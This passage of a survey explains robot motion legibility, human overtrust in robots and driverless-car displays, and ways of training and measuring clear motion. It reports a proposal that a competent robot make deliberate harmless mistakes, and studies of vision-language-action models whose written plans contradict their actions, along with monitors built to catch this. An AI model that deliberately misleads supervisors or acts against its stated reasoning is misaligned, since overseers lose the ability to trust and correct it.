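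The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing with its arms to an exit at the back of the building. All of them followed the robot, however badly it had performed earlier, instead of leaving the way they had come in, which was marked with exit signs. They questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it toward a dark room blocked by furniture.

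The robot's directions were very clear, but they did not help people remember that it was unreliable. The researchers suggest that people under time pressure had come to see the robot as an authority figure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes.

The volunteers may have been more reasonable than they seem. Walking away from smoke is sensible whoever suggests it, and they may have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger. These explanations fit the dark room less well. The experiment also didn't compare clearer with less clear directions, so it shows how strong overtrust can be, but not that legibility causes it.

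A follow-up, *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), tried to make the alarm more convincing by setting it off while people thought they were taking part in a different experiment. The robot offered to lead them to a distant exit they knew less well. The study tested 112 people under various conditions, and about 95% followed the robot. When nearly everyone follows, people can't be following a good robot much more often than a bad one, although following a robot to a working exit isn't overtrust in itself.

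Explanations may make people even more willing to follow a robot. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), a robot in a simulated emergency sent people one way while a crowd of animated characters went another. People were more inclined to follow the robot when it explained itself. That would be useful if the robot had detected a blocked staircase that the crowd didn't know about. But an explanation improves the calibration of trust only if it makes people follow good directions more than bad ones.

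### Displays that pedestrians believed

Carmakers could add a display to the outside of a driverless car to show pedestrians what the car is about to do. Such displays reliably raise trust. In *eHMI for All* (2026), a virtual-reality experiment in which people acted as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers, the average trust rating was 2.97 without a display and 3.72 with one. In the survey *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), 75% of people said they would trust a driverless car more if it had a display. The share who said they would immediately cross in front of the car rose from 0.65% without a display to 8.5% with one.

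Some of this extra trust is probably deserved. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025) tested vehicles that project their intended path onto the ground. Pedestrians trusted the vehicles more with the projection. Without it, some thought a vehicle stopping to let them pass had malfunctioned, and they became tense around it. But many found the projection hard to read quickly when a vehicle changed what it was doing.

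*External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when a display is wrong. Sixty people in a room-sized simulator decided when to cross a one-lane road in front of an automated car. They knew that a pulsing band of light on the car meant it was yielding. The researchers excluded seven people who kept walking out in front of cars that weren't stopping, leaving 53.

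During the first 36 crossings, the light came on 18 times, and the car yielded every time. On the 37th, the light came on with the car less than three seconds away, but the car kept going at 30 miles per hour. Nineteen of the 53 people were on the road when it passed, and some had walked far enough for the simulated car to hit them.

These people had some reason to trust the light, since the researchers had told them what it meant and it had been right all 18 times. But 18 successes are weak evidence about a rare failure. A light that was wrong 15% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of being right 18 times in a row. Someone who could die if the light is wrong needs much more certainty than that, and she can remove most of the doubt by waiting to see whether the car slows down.

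Average trust fell to about 2 out of 10 on the crossing where the light failed. It recovered almost at once, though not always to its old level. The light failed again after 12 more normal crossings. This time, five of the 25 people who normally saw the light a second after the car began to brake were on the road, compared with none of the 28 who normally saw it a second before. Kaleefathullah and colleagues had expected the early light to cause more overreliance. They suspect that the people who saw it early had learned from the first failure to use the extra time to check the car's motion.

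A display can also be accurate about its own car and still mislead pedestrians about other traffic. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), 45 young adults crossed a virtual road with two lanes of automated cars, which yielded in one lane but not in the other. Some displays gave the pedestrian an instruction, such as "Walk", while others described what the car was doing, such as "Braking". The researchers counted people as misled if they waited for an unusually short time and also spent unusually little time looking at the cars that weren't going to stop.

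When a yielding car in the far lane showed "Walk" and the near cars had no display, 24 of the 45 people were misled. Only five were misled when the far car showed "Braking" instead. This makes sense because a car that describes its own braking leaves the pedestrian to judge the rest of the road. But the result reversed when the near cars yielded and both lanes had displays. Descriptions on the near cars then misled about 30% of people, while instructions misled only 4%.

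People also crossed with smaller safety margins when there were displays. In the near lane, pedestrians and cars missed each other by an average of 2.6 seconds without displays and by averages of 1.2 to 1.9 seconds with displays in both lanes. Dangerous encounters in that lane were more common among people who trusted automated cars or their displays more, and less common among people who understood the displays better. These are only correlations, but we would expect them if trust rose faster than understanding.

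A car's motion shows more reliably than a display that the car is slowing down, because a light can come on while the car keeps its speed. Pedestrians can still draw the wrong conclusion from the motion, for example if the car is braking for somebody else and is about to speed up again.

### Showing people the situations that matter

People who watch a robot mostly see it in ordinary situations. Even if its motion is easy to read, it may reveal nothing about how the robot will behave in a dangerous situation that hasn't come up yet. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed showing people such situations in advance. They worked with policies, the rules (usually trained neural networks) that machines use to turn what they sense into actions.

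A critical state is a situation in which the choice of action matters a great deal, at least according to the policy's own estimates. One way to find these states is to calculate

(value of the best action) − (average value of all actions)

and pick the situations where the difference is largest. Suppose a car on an empty road values keeping its speed at 10, speeding up at 9.5 and slowing down at 9. The average is 9.5, so the difference is only 0.5. If the car ahead brakes hard, slowing down might be worth 8, keeping speed −20 and speeding up −30. The average is then −14 and the difference is 22, so this is a critical state.

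A list of critical states can reveal a problem with a policy by showing a wrong action in one of those states or by leaving out something important, such as a pedestrian crossing the road away from a crosswalk. In a preliminary online study, 72 people judged policies for the video game Pong. They lost trust when they saw a wrong action but reacted much less to an omission from the list. They were also overcautious. After seeing a policy act correctly in two critical situations, nearly half would still have taken control in a similar one.

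In the main study, 60 people judged two policies for simulated highway driving. The better policy crashed about once every 700 time steps and the worse one about once every 640, but the worse one failed in some simple traffic situations that the better one handled. A third of the people saw ten critical states from each policy, a third saw about ten random situations, and a third watched each policy drive for a minute. All the participants then said in which situations they would take control.

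Only those who had seen critical states took control significantly more often from the worse policy (p = .001). They also took control less often overall, so they relied on the policies more while telling them apart better. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had better resolution. Their trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly, which is another reason to look at what people do. The study is limited because nobody was in a real car, and the method requires users who know enough about driving to notice what is missing. Still, the method gave people evidence about situations they hadn't yet seen, which legible motion can't do alone.

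### People are stricter with a good robot

In a 2025 experiment by Wang and colleagues, 60 people supervised a physical robot arm. Legible motion didn't lead them to correct the arm earlier or more accurately, but the arm's competence made a large difference. For half of the supervisors, the arm was heading for the right hole in 75% of its 64 attempts, and for the other half in 25%. Both groups believed that the arm was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often, but it followed fixed paths and everyone got the full bonus.

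Wang and colleagues expected people to trust the competent arm too much and miss its mistakes, and to distrust the incompetent one and correct it needlessly. The opposite happened:

| | Competent arm | Incompetent arm |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that people failed to correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Good attempts that people corrected | 9.8% | 2.0% |

The incompetent arm was going wrong in 48 of its 64 attempts, so each supervisor missed about five mistakes. The competent arm was doing well in 48 attempts, and each supervisor interrupted about five of them. People also corrected the competent arm earlier than the incompetent one, with both predictable and legible motion. With legible motion, they stepped in after 13.6 seconds on average for the competent arm and 14.8 for the incompetent one.

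Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect a lot from a good robot and intervene at the first sign of trouble, but give a bad one the benefit of the doubt until it has clearly failed. Fatigue might also explain the missed mistakes, because people who have to push an arm to the right place 48 times will probably leave a few mistakes uncorrected. But people missed more mistakes in the first half of the session than in the second, which doesn't fit fatigue very well.

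If people are this strict with good robots, exaggerated motion could lead a supervisor to interrupt needlessly because it looks like the start of a mistake. Wang and colleagues advise designers of competent robots to avoid suboptimal motion. They also suggest that a competent robot might occasionally make a harmless mistake on purpose so that people interrupt it less. This might save some work, but it would mislead people about the robot's abilities.

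They found a different reason to prefer predictable motion when the robot was incompetent. People who pushed harder generally placed the shape more precisely, but for the incompetent arm this relationship was significantly weaker with legible than with predictable motion (p = .0075). A robot that treats a firm push as a precise instruction could therefore learn the wrong thing. So could a robot that treats a lack of correction as approval, since people left more than a tenth of the incompetent arm's mistakes uncorrected.

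### What the timing of a correction reveals

When a person grabs a robot's arm to correct it, the moment they choose gives the robot information even before they move the arm. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tried to use this timing to work out where the person wanted the arm to go. Their data came from 120 people who had supervised the same kind of shape-sorting task, with 3,585 corrections in 7,435 attempts.

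The researchers trained a model to predict when people would intervene, given the arm's path and the correct hole. It used seven features, including how directly the arm was heading for the hole and how efficient and legible its path was. They then used Bayes' rule to infer the correct hole from when a person intervened. For example, if people who want the red hole often intervene at a certain point on the path, and people who want the blue hole rarely do, an intervention there suggests that the person wants the red hole.

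The robot can combine this with the place where the person grabs it and the direction in which they begin to push:

P(hole) ∝ P(timing | hole)^0.8 × P(push | hole)^0.2

Suppose the timing of the correction has a probability of 0.3 if the person wants red and 0.1 if they want blue, and the push has a probability of 0.4 if they want red and 0.5 if they want blue. The push alone makes blue slightly more likely. Together, the timing and the push give red a probability of about 0.70, so the robot can start helping before the person finishes the correction.

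On corrections the model had not seen, the combination identified the goal better than either clue alone, but only when the researchers excluded corrections made in the last tenth of the path. When they included those, the combination did worse than the push alone. The arm is usually near the right hole by then, so the place where the person grabs it already indicates the goal. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go, because people nearly always released the arm very close to the goal.

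This limits the method's practical value, since many people waited until near the end to intervene. The method would be more useful if people corrected robots earlier. Legible motion should encourage that, but it did not in the 2025 experiment. The results of that experiment also make the timing of a correction harder to interpret. If people correct a competent robot sooner than an incompetent one, the same early push can mean a slight deviation by the competent robot or a serious error by the incompetent one. A robot would have to take its own record into account, and the person's opinion of that record may be out of date.

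### Sharing control with a robot

In the shared control of *Legible Shared Autonomy*, legible motion reveals the robot's guess about what the person with the joystick wants, and the strength of its help is meant to depend on how sure it is. At each moment the arm follows a mixture of two commands:

motion = β × (person's command) + (1 − β) × (robot's command)

The person's share, β, is 0.6 when the robot is at most 60% sure of the goal or the arm is still far away. It falls to as low as 0.2 as the robot becomes surer and the arm gets closer. For example, β is 0.45 when the robot is 90% sure and the arm is about halfway through the range of distances over which β changes.

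Halfway through a trial, people thought the robot had understood them only 38% of the time when its help was ordinary, but 96% of the time when its help was moderately legible. When the robot had in fact understood, the legible help corrected undertrust. But the experiments included no trials in which the robot was confidently wrong, so they can't show whether people's trust dropped when it should have.

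Suppose the arm is close to the wrong object and the robot is certain of its guess, so β is 0.2. If the person pushes the joystick fully away from that object while the robot commands full speed toward it, the formula moves the arm toward the wrong object at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of full speed. The person's push is evidence about what they want, so the robot should become less sure and give back control. But near an object, the person's command outweighs the robot's only once the robot's confidence has dropped below 70%, so a person can recognise the mistake at once and still be unable to stop it for a moment.

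The robot's confidence affects only its share of control. Its command always points clearly to the most likely object, even if that object's probability is 51% and another's is 49%. The person may notice that the robot is pulling less strongly, but could easily take the clear direction as a sign of high confidence. If the person then lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely, however low its confidence is.

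### When motion should show doubt

A robot could show its doubt by moving in a way that leads people to the same probabilities it has itself. In the example of the two cups, with the squared-speed cost and λ = 1, the observer's probability for the right-hand cup was 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)). Setting this equal to the robot's own confidence p gives the distance x that the hand should move to the right:

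x = ½ ln(p / (1 − p))

At 50% confidence the hand stays in the middle, at 70% it moves 0.42 units, or about four centimetres, to the right, and at 95% it moves about 15 centimetres. These distances are only a rough guide, because the sharper observer, with λ = 0.25, would be 97% sure after seeing the four-centimetre movement. The robot's confidence also has to be accurate. If the robot is right only half the time when it calculates 95%, a movement that expresses 95% will mislead observers. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore say developers should check a robot's confidence estimates against how often it is right.

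A robot should sometimes show a clear guess even when it is unsure. If a right guess saves the user two seconds of steering and a wrong one takes one second to correct, the robot should guess whenever it is more than 1/3 sure. With two cups, it is always at least 1/2 sure of the likelier one. The best argument for legible motion is that the user sees the guess early, when it is easy to correct. But if a wrong guess spills a hot drink and the user would gladly spend a minute to avoid that, the robot should be about 97% sure before it commits to one cup. Below that, it should keep both options open, slow down or ask.

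This applies to things a robot doesn't know and can't settle by itself, such as which cup somebody wants. If it is only undecided about its own next move, it should pick one. In a corridor experiment by Goyal and colleagues, people coordinated better with a robot that had picked a passing side at random than with one that showed no side, and hovering in the middle to express indecision would not have helped. A car that can't tell whether a shape at the kerb is a person can still slow down smoothly, which suits either possibility. Pagliarani and colleagues similarly recommend making motion more predictable as uncertainty grows and adding signals about what the robot will do next.

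A robot can also be certain of the goal but unsure whether it can achieve it. Suppose it knows that a patient wants the full jug and not the cup, but the jug may be too heavy for its grip. A perfectly legible reach would tempt the patient to let go too soon. The remedies Pagliarani and colleagues mention include moving in a way that expresses what the robot is unable to do and disclosing in advance that it is only partly reliable. The robot could also take some of the jug's weight while the patient is still holding it, and say so if it can't manage the rest.

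## Can a learned policy be trained to be legible or predictable?

Dragan and Srinivasa's planners search for a path using a cost function that an engineer wrote. Many newer robots instead use a learned policy, a large neural network trained on demonstrations that turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the soup in the basket" directly into movements. The policy doesn't use a cost function to compare paths, so engineers have nowhere to add a term for legibility.

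These robots also lack some of the information the formula needs. To calculate what an observer infers, a planner must have a list of possible goals and the most efficient path to each. The goals are easy to list when there are two cups on a table, but nobody can list them in advance for a kitchen where people may ask for anything. *SLOT-V* similarly points out that a hand-written model of an observer's expectations may be too simple for complex surroundings.

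Engineers can still use a hand-written cost function to score a movement after a network has produced it. Wang, for instance, uses path length as the cost when scoring legibility. Engineers can then train the network on the highest-scoring demonstrations, or reward it for movements that score well. Either way, the network learns to produce movements that score well, so it matters a lot whether the scores match people's judgments.

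### Learning what observers infer

One way to get a better grader is to show people many robot movements, record which goal they guess, and train a model to predict the guesses. *SLOT-V* describes a small network that scores each point on the path for one possible goal at a time. The score is higher if being at that point makes the goal seem more likely. The method adds up the scores for each goal and converts the totals into probabilities. If seven out of ten viewers guessed the right-hand cup, training adjusts the network until that cup's probability is about 0.7.

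Because the total covers the whole path, this model can account for how the robot reached its current position, which Dragan and Srinivasa's formula ignores. It also works on new tables, since it considers each goal separately and uses only the robot's position relative to that goal. The researchers trained it on scenes with two, three, five or six objects. On test scenes with four or eight objects, its accuracy was between 89% and almost 100%.

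But the answers it learned came from four hand-written scores, including the one by Dragan and Srinivasa, rather than from people. The test therefore shows that the network can imitate existing observer models, not that it can improve on them. It also needed about 10,000 paths to reach 80% accuracy, which *SLOT-V* describes as too many for people to label. That seems too pessimistic for a company that sells robots, since having ten people watch each path for ten seconds would take about 280 hours in total. People's guesses are noisier than a formula's, though, so the number of paths needed might be much higher.

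### Demonstrations, corrected by interventions

Pagliarani and colleagues propose a way to learn which motion people expect when they already know the goal. People demonstrate the motion they would choose or endorse, and engineers fit a probability distribution to the demonstrations. One option is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which keeps the rule that a motion becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises but infers the cost function from the demonstrations.

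Demonstrations can mislead because a robot's body differs from the demonstrator's. The second step therefore uses evidence from people working with the robot, namely how often they step in to stop or correct each kind of motion:

P(motion | goal) ∝ P_D(motion | goal) × P(no intervention | motion, goal)

P_D is the distribution from the demonstrations. Suppose a robot learns from them to pass a plate across a table. Half the demonstrators move the plate low over the table, 40% bring it round from the side, and 10% lift it over the top. When the robot copies the low route, its elbow sticks out toward the other person, who stops the robot half the time. People rarely stop it on the other routes.

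| Route | Share of demonstrations | Chance that nobody intervenes | Product | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| From the side | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Over the top | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The last column shows each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.71. The side route is now the most expected one, although more people demonstrated the low route.

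The weak point is that people may let a motion pass because they weren't looking. If they watch only half the time, they intervene half as often, and the probabilities become 0.44 for the low route and 0.46 for the side route. The evidence against the elbow almost disappears, even though people's expectations haven't changed. The same motion could also look less expected just because the robot is usually right, since people in the 2025 experiment by Wang and colleagues were stricter with a competent arm.

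Pagliarani and colleagues acknowledge that the original and revised distributions are proxies for what people expect, and want researchers to check them against measures such as how well people anticipate what the robot will do. They haven't tried the method on a robot yet.

### Making a movement out of noise

Demonstrators often do the same task in different ways. If half of them go round a vase on the left and half on the right, a network that learns the average will drive the robot's hand into the vase. Diffusion models largely avoid this. During training, engineers add random noise to demonstrated movements, and the network learns to predict the noise. To produce a new movement, the network starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, taking into account the goal and the robot's current state. The result resembles one of the demonstrated ways, and starting from different noise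 may produce a different one.

Bronars, Cheng and Xu, in *Legibility Diffuser* (2024), found a way to steer this process toward the most legible demonstrations. At each step the network makes three noise predictions: one for the true goal, one for a goal the observer might confuse with it, and one for no particular goal. The robot combines them as

noise = (1 + w) × (true goal) − αw × (other goal) − (1 − α)w × (no goal)

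where w is the strength of the guidance and α is the share of it that pushes away from the other goal. On a real arm, Bronars and colleagues used w = 5 and α = 0.9.

Guidance exaggerates only the parts of the motion that differ between goals. Suppose that at one step the prediction for the right-hand cup would move the hand 1 centimetre to the right, the prediction for the left-hand cup would move it 1 centimetre to the left, and the prediction for no goal would leave it where it is. The combined shift is 6 × 1 − 4.5 × (−1) − 0.5 × 0 = 10.5 centimetres to the right. If all three predictions would instead move the hand 2 centimetres forward, the combined shift is also 2 centimetres forward, because the weights (6, −4.5 and −0.5) add up to 1.

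A shift ten times the normal size can take the robot far from anything in its training data, and it often can't recover. Bronars and colleagues therefore reduce w as the movement goes on. On the real arm, they halved w each time the robot planned its next few actions, from 5 to 2.5 to 1.25. The movement is then most exaggerated early on, when observers need the information, and less so at the end, when the robot has to pick up the block.

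They tested this on an arm that had to reach for one of two neighbouring blocks. The legibility score measured the hand's distance from the wrong block, giving more weight to early moments. The least legible demonstration scored 0 and the most legible scored 1. In the real-world test, guidance raised the average from 0.42 to 0.68, and the arm still succeeded 97% of the time. Guidance helped much less in the hardest version of a simulated kitchen task, raising the score only from 0.22 to 0.26. A legible robot would start with the object that reveals its goal, but the human demonstrators had always handled the objects in the same order, with that one near the end, so there was hardly any legible behaviour to imitate.

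### An adjustable policy and one that checks the scene

*Legibility Diffuser* always aims for the most legible motion, while the Legibility Modulator, from *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, has an adjustable setting from −1 (ambiguous) to 1 (legible). One diffusion model draws a path with the requested legibility, and another turns that path into actions. The researchers trained both models on computer-generated curves that bulge in many directions, ranked by how strongly each point suggests the true goal.

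For the two cups, that ranking is based on the probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2x/σ²)), where σ is a constant that engineers choose. With σ = 1, this is the same expression that would have made Dragan and Srinivasa's planner send the hand out of the room without the predictability bound. The diffusion model keeps the hand within the workspace because it was trained only on curves that stay there, so its training data limit the motion roughly as the bound does.

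At its most legible setting, the Modulator matched *Legibility Diffuser* in simulated reaches for one of two blocks. In one of the three-dimensional tests, they scored 3.88 and 3.85 for distance from the wrong block, compared with 3.05 for a diffusion policy without guidance. All three methods always reached the target block. The Modulator's scale is a ranking, so the middle setting, 0, means the middle of the training curves. That is close to the straight path only if about as many curves bulge toward the wrong block as away from it.

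In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026), Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues describe a robot that chooses automatically between legible and efficient motion. They trained an ordinary diffusion policy, froze it, and added two small networks that adjust its output. One learned from the most legible 20% of demonstrations and the other from the most efficient 20%. Before moving, the robot computes an ellipse around the line from itself to its goal. If another possible goal lies inside the ellipse, the robot uses the legible style. Otherwise, it uses the efficient one.

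The researchers tested this in simulation with an arm reaching for one of two blocks and a wheeled robot driving to one of two places. They used a combined score that mostly counts distance from the wrong goal when the goals are close together, and mostly counts efficiency when they are far apart:

| Method | Arm, ambiguous scene | Arm, clear scene | Wheeled robot, ambiguous | Wheeled robot, clear |
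|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion policy | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| *Legibility Diffuser* | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Style-conditioned policy | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

The combined score rewards the switch that the new policy makes, so the policy's good results in clear scenes are not very surprising. The separate scores are more informative. In ambiguous scenes with the arm, the style-conditioned policy scored 0.70 for distance from the wrong block and 0.43 for efficiency, against 0.89 and 0.13 for *Legibility Diffuser*, so it was somewhat less clear but saved a lot of movement. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues also ran it on a real arm, where computing a movement took about five seconds, much the same as without the added networks. That delay would matter far more to a person waiting beside the arm than any bend in the path.

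Researchers did not have people judge the motion that any of these methods produced. They have shown that they can train a robot to keep its distance from the wrong goal, or to score well with a simple observer model. People would probably find some of this motion clearer, given the earlier experiments with bent reaches, but the planners in those experiments had limits that researchers had checked with people.

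### Rewarding clear motion and penalising surprise

Reinforcement learning tries out actions and gradually shifts a policy toward those that earn more reward. If the reward includes legibility, the policy can learn clear movements that nobody demonstrated. *SLOT-V* describes two early examples of this approach. Busch and colleagues asked people to guess the robot's goal and used their answers in the reward. Zhao and colleagues trained a network to predict the goal from part of a movement, then used that network to reward the robot.

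It is better to train on real people's guesses, but reinforcement learning may need many thousands of attempts, and few people would watch that many. The early attempts can also be dangerous, because the policy may hit someone before it learns not to. Bronars and colleagues give this as a reason to learn from recorded demonstrations instead. Most training therefore has to happen in simulation with a simulated observer, which brings back the problem of making the observer realistic.

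*Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (2023) trains a policy to be predictable without using an observer model. It adds a penalty to the reward based on the entropy rate, which measures how uncertain the robot's next state is when you know its past. Suppose a delivery robot often comes to a fork where both paths are equally good. If it picks at random, each choice adds one bit of uncertainty. If it goes left 90% of the time, each choice adds 0.47 bits, and if it always goes left, each adds zero. With the penalty, the policy learns to settle on one path.

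Penalizing a robot's entropy rate should help people who see it every day. But the penalty measures how well standard algorithms could forecast the robot. A robot that always makes the same pointless loop round a lamp post has an entropy rate of zero, yet it would still baffle a pedestrian who has never seen it before. Standing still is also perfectly predictable, so engineers have to set the penalty low enough that the robot does its job. If the forecast includes the people around the robot, it may also get more reward by avoiding them, which is a problem if its job is to hand them things.

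### Robots that write out a plan

Some robots run on vision-language-action models, networks that take in images and an instruction and produce actions. The newer models first write a short text about the scene and what to do next. A supervisor could read "now I need to pick up the soup" on a screen and know the robot's goal before its arm moves. This would solve much of the legibility problem for that supervisor, as long as the robot does what it wrote.

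A learned policy that states its intentions in text often doesn't act on them. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm. Most of the model's texts stated an intention to grasp or release something. The fingers then moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and moved no more than 2 millimetres in the rest. Some of the cases with little or no movement may not be real mismatches, since a hand that is already closed can't close any further. The opposite movements are harder to explain. When the stated intention was to release, the fingers closed nearly three times as often as they opened.

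The text seemed to make no difference to whether the robot succeeded, either. In 100 test runs, the arm succeeded 86% of the time with its own text, 90% when the researchers replaced the text with gibberish and 91% when they removed it. These differences weren't statistically significant. Karnik and colleagues also built a monitor that steers the model toward more accurate text as it writes. The share of correct statements about whether the hand was holding something rose from 69% to 90%, but the success rate stayed at about 78%.

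The same monitor did help Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model. In one scene, the model generated text calling for acceleration because the light for straight-ahead traffic was green, although the car was turning left and faced a yellow arrow. When the researchers substituted text that mentioned the arrow, the model planned a path that had the car slowing toward a stop. Across 300 difficult simulated drives, the monitor more than doubled the number of statements about braking and reduced the share of drives with collisions from 15.3% to 10.7%. The car's average excess speed, compared with the recorded drive, fell only from 2.57 to 2.27 metres per second. The text therefore influences how this car drives, but someone reading it still couldn't tell how hard the car was about to brake.

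*Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely reason why a robot would ignore its own plan. In the system it describes, one network plans a series of target positions and another generates the movements to reach them. Erasing the target from the plan changed the movements only 0.6% as much as redrawing the random noise from which the second network generates them. The second network also receives the camera images and the instruction, so if each training scene has only one sensible target, it can infer the right movements from the images without learning to use the plan.

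Xie and colleagues changed the training so that the target reaches every layer of the second network. They also blurred the target and sometimes left it out, to keep the network from relying on it as a shortcut. Erasing the target then reduced success on long simulated tasks by 7.4 percentage points, which shows that the robot was now using it. With the target intact, average success rose from 95.9% to 98.5%. On a real two-armed robot, the original system took so long to plan that the arms stood still 71% of the time, and a faster version cut this to 34%. Less time standing still also helps legibility, because people nearby can easily misread a pause.

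Another approach checks a trained model's actions without changing the model. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates several possible action sequences for each written step, simulates their outcomes, and has a second AI model pick the sequence whose outcome fits the text. In tests on familiar tasks, the written plans were always right, and most failures came from the actions. For example, the robot planned to take the soup but grabbed the cream cheese. Checking raised success on these tasks by 8%. The method needs to simulate outcomes well, which is much harder in a home than in a benchmark.

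Reinforcement learning can also reward agreement between a model's words and its actions. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, trained a critic to detect contradictions between the scene, each part of a driving model's text, and the planned path. They then rewarded the model for consistency, as judged by the critic, as well as for accurate driving. The scene, text and path all agreed in 61% of about 20,000 German scenes, compared with 43% for a model rewarded only for accuracy. The planned paths were slightly less accurate, with an average error of 4.32 metres instead of 4.17.

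The benefit in unusual situations is less certain. Foutter and colleagues edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model responded properly in both its text and its path in about five scenes (7.6%), against about three (4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5, which they describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. In one scene with a cyclist, the model trained only for accuracy wrote that it should slow down and then planned to speed up.

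A car's text and movement can agree even if the text had no influence on the movement, which Foutter and colleagues treat as a limitation of their method. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to know what the car will do next, as long as the two keep matching. But a supervisor who wants to correct the car by editing the text needs the text to influence the movement. That influence also matters in unfamiliar situations, where a mere correlation between text and movement may not hold. A pedestrian never sees the text, so the car's motion has to be clear to her anyway.

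### How the training goes wrong

A policy trained against a wrong observer model learns to exploit the model's errors. For example, the score that counts distance from the wrong goal keeps rising as the hand swings wider, long after a real person would have concluded that the robot was broken. The original legibility score does the same without a predictability bound. Imitation limits this problem because it keeps the robot close to what people demonstrated. Reinforcement learning has no such limit unless engineers add one, such as a penalty for moving too far from the demonstrations.

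The observer model can also correctly predict what people will infer from a robot's motion but fail to cover what they want to know. This happened in the corridor experiment by Goyal and colleagues, where one robot signalled its destination instead of the side on which it would pass. More training on the same reward would only have made that robot signal its destination more clearly. Engineers are unlikely to notice this problem if they test the policy with the observer model that trained it, so they need to test it with people.

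When people expect different things from a robot, copying the full variety of human behaviour makes it less predictable than always making the most common choice. Suppose 60% of people expect a robot to pass a pillar on the left and 40% on the right. A diffusion model that has learned this well goes left 60% of the time, so it matches a given person's expectation with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A robot that always goes left matches it with probability 0.60, and people can learn its habit.

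But then the same 40% are wrong every time. If many of them use wheelchairs and expect the robot to leave them the side with the ramp, the average hides a serious problem. Pagliarani and colleagues note that estimates of what people expect depend on whom the researchers ask. A sample of students would probably include almost no wheelchair users. A robot that adapts to each person could help, as could a visible rule about which side robots use.

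A learned policy can become unpredictable when something goes wrong, because demonstrations mostly show tasks going well. The policy may move well until its hand slips or someone blocks the camera, then jerk, freeze or suddenly start again because its training included few situations like this. A diffusion policy can also switch direction without any mishap. It may begin to swing left round an obstacle, then swing right because the random noise used to generate its next actions happened to produce that path.

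A rare lunge barely changes a robot's average score. Suppose a robot gets a predictability score of −1 on 99 runs and −20 on one run in which it lunges. Its average is −1.19, about the same as a robot that moves a little oddly every time but never lunges. Most people would much rather stand next to the second robot. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that one unexplained lunge may outweigh many normal trials. They recommend testing learned policies with failing sensors and ambiguous human movements, and giving the robot a simple fallback that people can recognise. For example, an arm that always stops, draws back slowly and then tries again would be slower than one that improvises, but people would know what it was doing after seeing it once or twice.

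## How can legibility and predictability be measured?

Engineers can use three kinds of evidence to detect a robot's sudden lunges or learn whether people can understand its ordinary motion. They can calculate a score from a model of the observer, ask people what they expect the robot to do or what they infer from its motion, or record what people do around it. A robot can do well on any one of these measures and still confuse people.

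### Scores from an observer model

Once engineers have an observer model, they can score thousands of paths overnight without recruiting anybody. Pagliarani and colleagues score predictability as

predictability = (1/N) × log P(motion | goal, situation)

P is the probability that the modelled person, who already knows the goal, assigns to the whole motion, and N is the number of steps into which engineers divide it. P is the product of the steps' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and dividing that sum by N gives an average per step. If every step has a probability of 0.5, the score is log 0.5 = −0.69 for both short and long reaches. The simpler score e^(−C) penalised longer reaches for their length alone.

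Averaging a score over the steps of one run, or over many runs, can hide a lunge, so it helps to report the worst step's score too.

Engineers can compare two robots' scores only if they used the same model, units and step length for both. Positions are continuous, so in practice P is a probability density, and its value changes if they switch from metres to centimetres.

For legibility, the usual score averages the probability of the true goal over time and gives early moments more weight. Suppose a model takes four readings during each of three reaches, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1:

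| Path | First reading | Second | Third | Fourth | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Bent | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Steady | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

For the straight path, the sum is (4 × 0.54 + 3 × 0.60 + 2 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.95) / 10 = 0.64. The bent path is clearly better, but the steady path scores highest, even though its observer is never more than 80% sure. That may not be enough for someone deciding where to put a hand. Shinde and colleagues avoid this problem by also recording the first-confidence time, when the probability of the true goal first reaches a chosen level. With the level at 0.9, the bent path reaches it by the third reading and the straight path by the fourth, but the steady path never reaches it.

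They also use a clarity score that doesn't require knowing the true goal, so a monitor can calculate it while the vehicle is driving:

clarity = 1 − (observer's uncertainty / greatest possible uncertainty)

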